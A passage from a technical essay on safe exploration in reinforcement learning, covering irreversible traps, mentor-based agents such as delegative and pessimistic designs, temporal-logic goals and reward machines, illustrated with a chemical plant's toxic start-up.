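Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every switching step up to 100, and the probability of "for ever" rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455,

where 0.45 is the value of losing one step's reward and then earning ½ per step. That is less than 0.5, and waiting doesn't help, because action 0 gives no information about action 1. The agent never explores again. By the same calculation, a failure at step 9 would already be enough to stop it.

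If the switch does come at step 150, the agent earns ½ per step for ever when it could have earned 1, so it is not asymptotically optimal. But it had assigned a probability below one per cent to any switch, so stopping was reasonable. A failed attempt here loses only half a unit of reward. If it could also destroy the agent, stopping would be even more sensible. One of the paper's three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and so accepted that he might miss something wonderful for the rest of his life.

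Leike and colleagues give an example of how much reward the extra exploration can lose. One action gives a reward slightly below 1, exactly one of n others gives 1, and the rest give 0. Suppose the first action gives 0.99, n is 1,000 and the discount factor is 0.9. A Bayesian agent that considers the others equally likely to be the best one keeps taking the first action. Thompson sampling tries about 500 of the others before it finds the best one. If each try takes a single step, it needs about 50,000 further steps to catch up with the Bayesian agent. If some of the 1,000 actions released gas, Thompson sampling would probably have tried those as well.

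*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats AIXI's failure to converge as a defect that better exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can alleviate. In an environment with traps, this exploration brings back the problem AIXI had avoided.

The Bayesian approach also has a serious weakness, because the agent's behaviour depends on its prior. Leike and colleagues report that a sufficiently bad prior can make the agent follow almost any policy, however poor, as long as that policy earns some reward. When a reader of the forum post asked why one shouldn't simply use Bayesian optimality, Cohen answered that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. The agent makes a trade-off between learning and staying safe, but nobody can say in general that it makes the right one. Cohen would rather have a trusted person explore on the agent's behalf. An agent that is wrongly confident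 that the toxic start-up is harmless would choose it even with no drive to explore.

### Is asymptotic safety the best anyone can prove?

Cohen raised a related question in another forum post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*. He had proved, under some assumptions, that a certain agent eventually becomes harmless with probability 1, but he wanted a design that is safe for its whole lifetime. He doubted that anyone could prove lifetime safety, even for an agent that correctly learns from observation what people want.

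His argument uses cosmic rays, which occasionally flip bits in a computer's memory. An agent that can learn almost any set of human values must be able to learn terrible ones, so some sequence of observations would convince it that everybody would be better off dead. There is a tiny but positive probability that cosmic rays will flip exactly the bits needed to produce that sequence in memory, so the probability that the agent is safe for its whole lifetime is below 1. In the long run, though, the share of flipped bits settles at a very low rate. A competent learner should be able to cope with that, so the agent is presumably still safe asymptotically.

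Cohen says he would happily take the risk of such cosmic rays. He wants to know what designers should try to prove if lifetime safety with probability 1 is impossible and asymptotic safety is too weak.

The first reply is "Faster convergence?" Another mentions delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can hand decisions to an adviser and has a bound on its regret. In a third, a commenter objects to the post's title, arguing that the post shows only that nobody yet has concrete results stronger than asymptotic safety. This commenter suggests a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bound, under which the agent would be within ε of optimal by some time T with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ shrinks as T grows. The commenter expects such bounds to be possible in MDPs, but probably not in general environments.

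The commenters who want finite bounds have the stronger argument. The cosmic-ray argument rules out a probability of exactly 1, which no engineer expects of any machine. Suppose the chance of a fatal memory error is one in a trillion per hour. The total risk over fifty years is then about one in 2.3 million, which is a useful guarantee for a fixed period. The same hourly risk makes failure certain over an unlimited future.

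But faster convergence alone would not have protected the plant's workers. An agent that becomes optimal by step 11 has converged very fast, but the toxic start-up lasts ten steps and is already over by then. The suggested PAC bound has the same gap because it covers the agent's behaviour at time T but not before. Lattimore and Hutter extend their remark about inescapable "hell" states to PAC algorithms. A bound that protects the workers has to limit the probability of the release from the first step.

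## Learning from a mentor instead of by trial and error

An agent that knows nothing about the plant cannot keep the risk of a release low from the first step by experimenting, because its first experiment may cause one. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue that a good final policy is worth little if the agent did irreparable damage while finding it. They want guarantees that cover the whole run, including the learning, so the agent needs a source of knowledge about the danger other than its own experiments.

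*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives two ways to supply this knowledge. Designers can write a formal specification, or a person can stay available while the agent acts. Kosoy prefers the second, since much of what experts know is intuitive and hard to formalise.

A mentor is a trusted supervisor whom the agent can ask which action to take. Answering such questions is easier than vetoing dangerous actions, because the mentor only has to know one safe thing to do next. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that a mentor may never carry out some dangerous sequence of actions, simply because it is complicated, yet still fail to recognise it when a machine begins it.

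### The chance of getting through the whole run

In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues study an agent that faces T rounds. In each round it observes an input, such as a set of sensor readings, and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff μₜ is the probability that no catastrophe happens in round t, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product

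μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. If the mentor avoids catastrophe with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04. Plaut and colleagues require regret to go to zero as T grows, and call such regret subconstant. Ordinary learning theory requires only that the loss per round go to zero.

Suppose the mentor runs no risk of catastrophe and the agent runs a risk of 1/√T in each of T rounds. The risk per round is 1 per cent when T is 10,000 and 0.1 per cent when T is a million. The agent passes the ordinary test because its average risk approaches zero as T grows, but its chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without a catastrophe is about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

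| Risk in each round | Chance of catastrophe, T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | 99.997% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1/T | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 1/(T√T) | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The total risk goes to zero only in the last row. The agent knows T in advance and can be more cautious in a longer run. Within any single run, the total risk never decreases.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because nobody observes the probability of a catastrophe, only whether one happened. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

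### Why asking for help is not enough

An agent that asks its mentor for help in every round is as safe as the mentor, but it saves the mentor no work. Plaut and colleagues therefore also require the share of rounds with questions to go to zero, so the agent must act on answers it received in other situations.

They assume that this works for similar situations, and call the assumption local generalisation. If the mentor chose some action in situation x′, then taking the same action in situation x adds at most

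L × (distance between x and x′)

to the risk of following the mentor's own choice in x, where L is a constant.

Even so, they prove that the worst-case regret approaches 1 for any agent whose share of questions goes to zero. In the worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

An example with invented numbers shows why. The input is a reading between 0 and 1, L is 1, and there are two actions. The range is divided into 20,000 equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe, and the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges to 1/40,000 in the middle. A separate coin toss decides which action is safe in each section, so an answer in one section gives no information about any other.

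If the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds, it learns the safe action in at most 5 per cent of the sections. In the rest it has to guess, and about half its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess has, on average, a 1/80,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. After about 475,000 wrong guesses, the chance that no catastrophe has happened is about 0.3 per cent.

The problem is hard because the mentor's rule can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the rule belongs to a known class of policies that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. One measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which its policies can assign two actions in every possible combination. The class of rules "open the valve if the pressure is above some level" has a VC dimension of 1 rather than 2, because no such rule opens the valve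 at a low pressure and keeps it shut at a higher one. In the example with 20,000 sections, the dimension is 20,000, and the proof works only if the dimension grows without limit.

A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are somewhat random and not too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary can choose every input exactly, the positive result requires the stricter condition of a finite Littlestone dimension. Even the valve rules don't meet it, because the adversary can always pick a pressure at which the agent is still unsure.

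### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

Under these assumptions, an agent can achieve subconstant regret while asking the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds. It uses a version of Hedge, a standard learning algorithm that gives every candidate policy a weight. In randomly chosen rounds, the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weight of each candidate that would have acted differently. In the other rounds, it draws a candidate with probability proportional to its weight and searches its stored answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that candidate's action. If that situation is similar enough to the current one, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

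Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check limits the risk of each mistake. If we ignore constants and logarithms, an agent with a single sensor reading as input makes about 100 mistakes in a million rounds. Each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the total is at most about 1 per cent. The agent asks the mentor in about one round in ten.

When the toxic start-up first becomes possible, the agent has no stored answers, so it asks its mentor. A mentor who would never cause a release then starts the plant cleanly.

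The guarantee weakens quickly as inputs become more detailed, because the agent has to collect answers from all over the space of possible inputs. With n numbers as input, the regret bound is of the order of

T^(−1/(2n+1)).

With ten sensor readings and a million rounds, the regret bound is about 0.52, and the agent may ask the mentor in 72 per cent of rounds. Reducing the bound tenfold would take 10²¹ times as many rounds.

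### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The 2024 model covers only avoiding catastrophe, and in it the agent and mentor are evaluated on the same inputs. An agent in an MDP also has to earn reward, and its actions determine which states it reaches. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could earn reward and avoid catastrophe in a single run of an MDP with irreversible mistakes, while both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than T. The 2025 follow-up gives such an agent.

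There, Plaut and colleagues compare a run by the mentor with a separate run by the agent from the same starting state. Unlike asymptotic optimality, this comparison includes the reward lost at every later step if the agent ruins its plant, as policy D does, while the mentor's plant keeps running.

The proof starts from an algorithm for the easy case and adapts it in three stages. The figures below are again for a million steps and a single number as input, and they omit constants and logarithms.

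1. The original algorithm sees the mentor's choice after every step and makes about one mistake. The adapted version sees it at only one step in 32, chosen at random, and makes about 32 mistakes.
2. The agent now also asks in unfamiliar states. Each remaining mistake then adds at most 0.001 to the risk, and the total is about 0.032.
3. The algorithm needs no further change to earn reward. The 0.032 also limits the chance that the agent's run departs from the course the mentor's run would have taken. Such a departure costs at most 1 unit of reward per step, so the expected loss is at most about 0.032 × 1,000,000, or 32,000 units.

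The last stage works only because the total risk goes to zero. If it stayed constant, multiplying it by T would give a loss that grows in proportion to T.

The bound on reward is still weak for an operator who worries about temporary harm. It limits the loss to 32,000 units if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the plant's rewards range from −1000 to 1, so it allows a loss of 32 million, enough for about 3,000 toxic start-ups. The second stage, which the same algorithm meets, protects the workers. If the mentor would never cause a release from any state, the expected number of releases in the whole run is at most about 0.032.

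This bound also covers harm that the reward does not record. The agent never sees the payoffs, so the same run meets the bound for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation. Somebody going blind can therefore count as a catastrophe, even if the plant's output stays the same.

### Delegation to an advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy had already proved a bound on regret with a mentor, whom she calls an advisor, for environments with a finite number of states. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and the advisor's behaviour, and drops those that become too improbable. It regularly draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, it delegates the step to the advisor.

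A reader of the forum post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* asked whether the agent takes an action only after seeing a human take it in the same state. Kosoy answered that the agent generalises from its observations and only needs to be confident enough that the advisor could take the action.

In every state, the advisor must avoid actions that lose long-run value and take an optimal action with at least some small probability ε. An advisor who picks the best action only one time in a hundred can meet these conditions, and the agent will learn to pick it nearly always. With a discount factor γ, the agent's loss as a share of the highest possible value is on the order of (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is on the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4). At γ = 0.9999, these expressions equal 0.1 and 10.

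Both bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5. With 100 hypotheses, this factor is 1,000, and the bound is informative only if the agent plans about a trillion steps ahead.

The condition on long-run value depends only on the long-run average, so in the plant it excludes the ruinous policy D but not the toxic start-up B. An advisor who always starts the plant cleanly even violates the condition if the slightly more productive C is available. The theorem therefore protects against permanent loss of reward but not against temporary harm. The rule that the agent takes only actions the advisor might take is what would keep it from releasing gas.

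### Pessimism about unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter drop the restriction to finite MDPs. Their agent has a prior over a countable set of possible environments, which can include every environment a computer could simulate. At each step, it selects the most probable environments until their total probability reaches a threshold β, say 99 per cent. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those environments. The agent also estimates the mentor's reward by sampling from its beliefs. It defers to the mentor if this estimate is sufficiently above its own worst-case reward, or if every policy has a worst-case reward of zero.

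Suppose that nobody has ever opened a certain relief valve. Consider a hypothesis that matches the true environment exactly until the valve opens and then predicts a reward of 0 for ever. No observation can count against it while the valve stays shut, so its probability remains a fixed fraction c of the true environment's. If β is high enough, this hypothesis is always among those the agent considers, and opening the valve has a worst case of zero. The agent either does something else or defers to the mentor. (The proof that asymptotically optimal agents try everything uses the opposite hypothesis, in which opening the valve leads to paradise.)

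For any such event, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true environment. Suppose w is 0.01 and c is 0.001. To keep this probability below 1 per cent, β must be at least 0.9999999. A long period of mentor control before the agent takes over would raise w and allow a lower β.

This bound covers the agent's whole lifetime and applies even to events the designers cannot describe. But c tends to be small for events that take a long description, and the designers cannot calculate c for an event they cannot describe, so they have to choose β without knowing how much pessimism they need.

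The performance results are only asymptotic. In the limit, the agent's value is at least the mentor's, and the probability that it asks the mentor goes to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward ½, the agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is.

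*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) achieves a similar effect with a simpler design and also gives a rate at which the agent learns. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is also possible. If L is 1,000 and the agent now expects 0.9 per step, it will reject an untried plan that offers 1 per step when it sees more than about a one in 10,000 chance of getting −1,000 per step for ever. The agent lets a mentor act whenever its expected value drops to −1 or below, and at random times that become rarer. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if a sufficiently short program can detect an event, the agent's own policy never causes that event before a mentor has.

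They also prove that the agent performs about as well as its best mentor at all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. The constants are large because the bound grows with the square of L. For L = 1,000, the bound is uninformative for the first 10²⁰ steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem's schedule also keeps the mentors in control about 70 per cent of the time around step one million, and still about 4 per cent around step one trillion.

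Like asymptotic optimality, the performance results in both papers assess the agent from its current position, so they would hold even if the plant were already ruined. Only the separate results on unprecedented events show that ruin is unlikely.

### Mentee and its test on a grid

Cohen and colleagues responded to their theorem on destruction by building Mentee, an agent that lets a mentor do all its exploring. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs.

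The probability that the agent defers to the mentor provably goes to zero, because the agent starts with a finite amount to learn. If the agent does not become ever more far-sighted, its policy is provably at least as valuable as the mentor's in the limit.

Both theorems are asymptotic, and both can hold after Mentee has fallen into a trap. Cohen and colleagues write that Mentee's exploration is guaranteed to be safe, but that there is "no guarantee of the agent's safety on the whole". When Mentee is not exploring, it may generalise badly from what it has seen and destroy itself while pursuing reward.

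Mentee was tested on the same 10×10 grid with permanent traps on which the three asymptotically optimal agents failed. Dispensers at least five moves from the start give a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knows where the traps are and avoids them, but otherwise moves at random.

Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and its own mentor. It deferred to its mentor on about one in fifteen steps (0.067 ± 0.025). A mentor that wandered at random was good enough because Mentee only needed to learn which routes were safe and where the dispensers were. It could then go directly to a dispenser.

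The test favours Mentee in two ways. The mentor never makes a mistake about traps, which real supervisors cannot match. Mentee's prior also gives each unknown cell a one-in-four chance of being a trap, so even an agent that only maximises expected reward has reason to avoid them. An agent that assumed unknown cells were harmless would lack this protection whenever the mentor was not in control.

| Agent | What the mentor must be like | Bound on harm over the whole run | Bound on performance |
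|---|---|---|---|
| Asks when the situation is unfamiliar | Follows a fixed rule from a known, learnable class | Total risk beyond the mentor's goes to zero as T grows | Loss per step against the mentor goes to zero |
| Delegative | Never loses long-run value, sometimes acts optimally | Only for harm that lowers long-run reward | Close to the best possible as γ approaches 1 |
| Pessimistic | Follows one of a countable set of rules | Small chance of causing any given new event | Reaches the mentor's level in the limit |
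| Golden Handcuffs | At least one mentor available at every step | Causes no simple event before a mentor does | Matches the best mentor at all but about T^(2/3) steps |
| Mentee | Follows one of a countable set of rules | None | Reaches the mentor's level in the limit |

### Mentors who make mistakes

Most of these bounds compare the agent with its mentor, so they are worth little if the mentor is dangerous. Suppose a mentor has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe for a million rounds is about 0.005 per cent, so an agent certain to cause one in that time would have a regret of only 0.00005. To have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for a million rounds, the mentor's risk must be about one in 100 million per round. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better to avoid an application if no almost perfectly safe mentor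 exists for it.

A single mistake by the mentor also matters for the pessimistic agent, because once the mentor has caused a gas release, the event is no longer unprecedented and the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing another. More mentors make this worse, since the Golden Handcuffs agent reliably avoids only what all its mentors avoid. Adding a skilled but careless mentor therefore improves the performance guarantee but weakens the safety guarantee.

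### Situations that only look similar

Local generalisation fails if a small difference between two situations matters a great deal. Plaut and colleagues discuss two X-rays, one showing a spot of 3 millimetres and the other a spot of 3.1 millimetres. The images would look alike to an agent that measures only size, even if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres. They reply that a better description of the images would place them far apart. The agent does not need to know this description, as long as it can reliably measure how unfamiliar its situation is.

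They acknowledge that their algorithm in effect requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. The bound on the total risk also depends on the constant L. In the example with a million steps, the bound was 0.032 for L = 1. If a boiler goes from safe to certain explosion within a thousandth of the input range, L is at least 1,000 and the bound rises to at least 32, which is meaningless for a probability.

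### Agents without a mentor

When many machines are in use, there may not be enough people to supervise each one. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that cannot ask anyone for help but can always abstain, for a reward of 0. If it acts, it earns at most 1 and may lose any amount. The agent knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation, and rewards change only gradually with distance from it.

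They show that an agent needs caution, but that caution isn't always enough. An agent that always acts in the first round, regardless of the input, can have an infinite expected loss. But if every input is very unfamiliar, no agent can do well. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, and acting gives a reward of either 1 every time or −999 every time, with equal probability. An agent that acts even once has a 50% chance of losing 999, and one that never acts has a 50% chance of missing out on 1,000.

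Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that acts only in a limited region around the familiar situation and stops where the evidence shows that acting is harmful. Its regret grows more slowly than T if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

Abstaining helps only where doing nothing is safe. The owners of a cold plant can leave it switched off, but there is no equivalent for an aircraft in flight. An agent that abstains also doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted.

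### Gains the mentor would not pursue

A mentor who insists on clean start-ups will never demonstrate policy C, so an agent that matches the mentor gives up the extra one per cent of output that policy C would produce. The owners should want that here, but the same caution also blocks harmless improvements. If nobody has tried a cleaner way to start the plant, it is as unprecedented as a new kind of accident, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave it to the mentor to try first.

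The agents can still outperform their mentors by doing more consistently what the mentors do only sometimes. Kosoy's agent can earn nearly optimal reward even when its advisor rarely acts optimally, and Mentee did better than a mentor who wandered at random.

Some dangers are harder to handle because the mentor cannot avert them. If the plant is already overheating and the operator does not know how to stop it, matching the operator means letting it burn. Kosoy raises this problem in the forum discussion with a different example. People might want an AI system to block other, dangerous AI systems, which its human advisor could not do alone. She describes an extension of her model that no longer requires the advisor's policy to be perfectly safe and allows it a small probability of losing long-term value.

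## Goals that only have to be met eventually

Designers can write a formal specification, often a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), instead of relying on a mentor. The agent's score is then the probability that its run satisfies the formula.

A short formula can forbid the toxic start-up. But an agent that learns by trial and error has trouble with such a formula, because a single mistake violates it permanently. Kazemi and colleagues therefore restrict their method to goals that no finite initial stretch of behaviour can violate.

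### Four formulas for the plant

LTL builds formulas from simple statements that are true or false at each step. In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2024) train agents in a world of coloured regions, where a goal might be to reach blue at some point, to reach green and stay there, or to avoid blue until reaching yellow. The table gives similar formulas for the plant, where "run" means the plant operates normally, "gas" means gas is escaping, and ¬ means "not".

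| Formula | Meaning | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F run | The plant runs at some point (eventually) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| G ¬gas | Gas never escapes (always) | yes | no | no | no |
| F G run | From some point on, the plant always runs (eventually always) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| ¬gas U run | The plant runs at some point, and no gas escapes before then (avoid until reach) | yes | no | no | no |

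Both G ¬gas and ¬gas U run single out A, the clean start-up, but only G ¬gas also forbids gas releases after start-up. A plant that starts cleanly and releases gas a year later satisfies ¬gas U run but violates G ¬gas.

"Gas never escapes" is a safety property. Every run that violates a safety property does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing later can repair the violation. A liveness property, such as "the plant runs at some point", is one that some continuation can still satisfy after any finite beginning. The definition considers every conceivable continuation, including ones that a ruined plant could not produce. The formula ¬gas U run is neither a safety nor a liveness property. An early release violates it permanently, but a plant that stays off forever without releasing gas also violates it, even though switching the plant on at any step would have satisfied it.

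Kazemi and colleagues use a stricter condition called absolute liveness. A run that satisfies an absolute liveness goal must still satisfy it when any finite sequence of steps is added to the start. The goal "an alarm sounds at the first step, or the plant runs at some point" is a liveness property but not an absolute one. A run with an alarm at the first step and no normal operation satisfies this goal, but the same run with one silent step added to the start does not.

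Putting F in front of any formula that some run can satisfy turns it into an absolute liveness goal. This lets the method handle many more goals, but it can change their meaning. "Gas never escapes" becomes F G ¬gas, or "from some point on, no more gas escapes". All four start-ups satisfy the new goal, including D, which ruins the plant.

### Learning a goal in one unbroken life

If the goal is "gas never escapes" and the agent causes a release at step 3, every later policy scores 0 and the agent has nothing left to learn. By contrast, past events cannot violate an absolute liveness goal. In a communicating environment, the maximum probability of satisfying such a goal is 0 or 1. If the agent can satisfy it at all, it can do so by staying within some set of states. It can reach those states from anywhere, and what happens on the way does not affect whether it meets the goal.

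To turn the goal into rewards, Kazemi and colleagues translate the formula into an automaton with a finite number of memory states and rules for moving between them. Some of these moves count as successes, and a run satisfies the formula if the automaton can make infinitely many of them. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each success. An ordinary average-reward algorithm then learns which action to take for each combination of environment state and memory state.

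This can fail because the automaton that serves as memory may be unable to undo a choice. For the goal "eventually always a, or eventually always not a", it has to commit to one option and cannot switch. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that resets the memory to its initial state, for a penalty, and leaves the environment unchanged. Suppose every policy that keeps resetting does so at least once per 100 steps on average. A penalty of more than 100 then gives all of these policies a negative average reward, while a policy that stops resetting earns at least 0. So the best policy resets only finitely often. The part of its run after the last reset satisfies the goal, and by absolute liveness so does the whole run.

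The reset is harmless only because the goal does not depend on the past. If the goal were "gas never escapes", the same action would erase the record of the release.

Kazemi and colleagues tested the method on ten environments with between 4 and 2,592 states, against two earlier methods that use discounted rewards. They gave each method 200 randomly drawn settings per environment and 10 million steps without restarts. In many environments, no setting of the earlier methods produced a policy that satisfied the goal. In every environment, some settings of the new method produced a policy certain to satisfy the goal.

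When the earlier methods could restart from a good initial state, the results were mixed. The new method learned one task in 1 second, while the others took 20 and 10 seconds, but it took 16 seconds on another task that they learned in about 3. The tests measure only the quality of the final policy and the time needed to learn it, so an agent that caused many accidents during training could score as well as one that caused none.

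### Discounting only the successes

The earlier methods needed carefully chosen discount factors. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give an example in which ordinary discounting picks the wrong action. One action always leads to a loop with a success every other step. Another has some probability, say 0.9, of leading to a loop with a success at every step, and otherwise leads to a dead end. The goal requires only that successes never stop, so the first action is certain to satisfy it. But with a reward of 1 per success and a discount factor of 0.99, the first action has a discounted value of about 50 and the second about 90.

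Their remedy, eventual discounting, does not count the time between successes. The first success has a weight of 1, the second γ and the third γ², however many steps lie between them. The certain loop is now worth 100 and the gamble 90, so the agent correctly chooses the loop.

Voloshin and colleagues prove that the best policy under this score comes close to the highest possible probability of satisfying the goal. The gap is at most

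2 × log(1/γ) × N,

where N is the largest expected number of successes, under any policy, in runs that fail in the end. At γ = 0.99, the gap is at most 10 percentage points if N is 5. If N is 50, the bound is above 1 and therefore useless.

For the goal "from some point on, the plant always runs", eventual discounting gives the clean start-up A and the toxic start-ups B and C the same score of 100. A plant that released gas for a thousand years before its first normal step would also score 100.

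Jackermeier and Abate object that the method ignores how long an agent takes to reach its goal. They discount every step instead, and accept that the agent may be slightly less certain to reach the goal in exchange for speed. Discounting does not help the plant's workers, because A and B both take ten steps and so still tie. If rushing shortened B's start-up to five steps, B would score higher than A.

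### Why no penalty for the release is large enough

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that average reward cannot work for some goals if rewards depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

The proof uses a car that is either on the road or at a petrol station. When it is on the road, it can stay or drive to the station. When it is at the station, it drives back to the road. The goal is to visit the station exactly once.

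Suppose there were rewards for which every policy with the highest average also met the goal. Under such a policy, the car visits the station once, which takes two steps, and spends the rest of time on the road. Its average is therefore the reward for staying on the road. A car that never visits the station has the same average, which is the highest, but fails the goal. This contradicts the assumption, so no such rewards exist.

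A bonus for reaching the station doesn't help. If the bonus is small, the car loses nothing by never going, and if it is large, the car gets the most reward by going back repeatedly.

The same reasoning shows that no penalty for the release can separate A from B if both start-ups end in the same running state. C ends in a different, more productive state, so the designer could rank A above C by lowering the reward for that state. But that would also penalise a plant that had reached it cleanly.

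### A reward that depends on the past

A reward machine solves this problem by adding a finite memory to the reward function. It has a fixed set of memory states, a rule that updates the memory after every transition, and a rule that sets the reward from the memory state and the transition. For the car, three memory states are enough: no visits, one visit, and more than one. The reward is 1 per step in the one-visit state and 0 in the others. The average reward is then 1 if the car visits exactly once and 0 otherwise.

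The plant needs only two memory states, "clean" and "released". In the clean state the agent earns the usual rewards. Once any gas escapes, the memory switches permanently to "released", where every reward is 0. A still averages 1, while B, C and D average 0, so A is the only good policy.

The machine works because it turns a temporary harm into a permanent loss of reward, which lowers the average. The machine also penalizes lasting harm, such as the workers' blindness, if the designer ties the memory to that harm and somebody can detect it.

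If the machine sets all reward after a release to 0, every policy averages 0 from then on, so the agent has no reason to restart the plant or prevent another release. A machine that instead subtracts 0.5 per step after a release gives averages of 1 for A, 0.51 for C, 0.5 for B and −0.5 for D. The agent still has a reason to keep the plant running after an accident. To discourage further releases, the machine has to count them and increase the deduction each time. A machine with finite memory can count only up to some limit, and releases beyond that limit do not lower the long-run average.

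The repair also doesn't fix asymptotic optimality, which compares the agent's reward with the best still attainable. Once the memory records a release, the best attainable reward is also 0, so B, C and D still pass.

The designer has to know in advance which events to record. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) presents an algorithm that infers the reward machine from the agent's exploration, even if the rewards are noisy. In the plant, however, an agent would have to release gas before it could learn that later rewards depend on the release.

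*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes reward machines as less expressive than LTL because they cannot express conditions on an infinite sequence. Averaging their rewards over the long run makes up for this. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows how to build a reward machine for any LTL formula so that every policy with the highest average reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

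The machine picks a fixed routine that would satisfy the goal if the agent followed it for ever. It gives the agent a reward of 1 per step until the agent departs from the routine. Rewarding the agent just for being somewhere it could satisfy the goal would not work, because if the goal were to visit the station again and again, a car could collect the full reward while staying on the road.

If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine must also record every transition so far, which makes its size grow exponentially. Even the car has 72 conceivable transitions between combinations of position and memory, and so 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, conceivable records, though it could produce only a few of these.

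### What the memory costs

Suppose the gas disperses, everybody recovers and the plant runs as before. Even then, the reward machine's memory still records a release and can never return to "clean". This adds a trap to a system that had none, so the communicating assumption behind most average-reward algorithms no longer holds. The reset that Kazemi and colleagues use would restore the assumption, but only by erasing the record of the release.

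*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives an algorithm that doesn't need the assumption. It solves a series of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, and a standard algorithm looks for a policy within 1/k of the best, with a failure probability of at most 1/k². These bounds add up to about 1.64, a finite total, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round onwards, every policy the algorithm finds has the highest possible average reward.

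Nobody can say in advance which round that is. The algorithm also needs a simulator to test policies without real-world consequences. An operator with only the real plant would have to let the agent make its mistakes there.

*Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) gives the first bounds on how quickly a version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm, converges with hierarchical reward machines. Bringing the expected error below ε takes on the order of 1/ε² updates, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof relies on a contraction: a fixed number of updates shrinks the differences between any two sets of estimates by a constant factor. This implies that the best average reward is the same from every state. The proof therefore does not cover the plant's machine, where the best average is at least 1 before a release and 0 after it.

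*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) breaks environments where the best average reward can differ between states into a hierarchy of parts. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) studies goals that must be met again and again, and finds that one of the main difficulties is identifying the sets of states an agent can stay in forever. Ordinary average-reward learning does not have this difficulty.

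### Deadlines and what an agent can learn

Without extra information about the environment, no algorithm can do better than learning in the limit for most temporal goals. A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee lets the designer calculate beforehand how many steps learning needs. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL goal allows such a guarantee if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies the goal. "No gas escapes in the first 1,000 steps" meets this condition, but "gas never escapes" and "the plant runs at some point" do not.

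Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, illustrate the difficulty with an example. An agent that wants to stay safe for ever has two actions. One carries no risk, while the other has a small chance δ of causing a permanent failure at each step, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Even a tiny risk leads to failure with probability 1 if it is repeated for ever, so the safe action scores 1 and the risky one 0. If δ is one in a million, an agent that tries each action 1,000 times has a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing no failure, in which case it can only guess which action is safe. More trials would reveal this risk but miss a smaller one, so no fixed number of trials is always enough.

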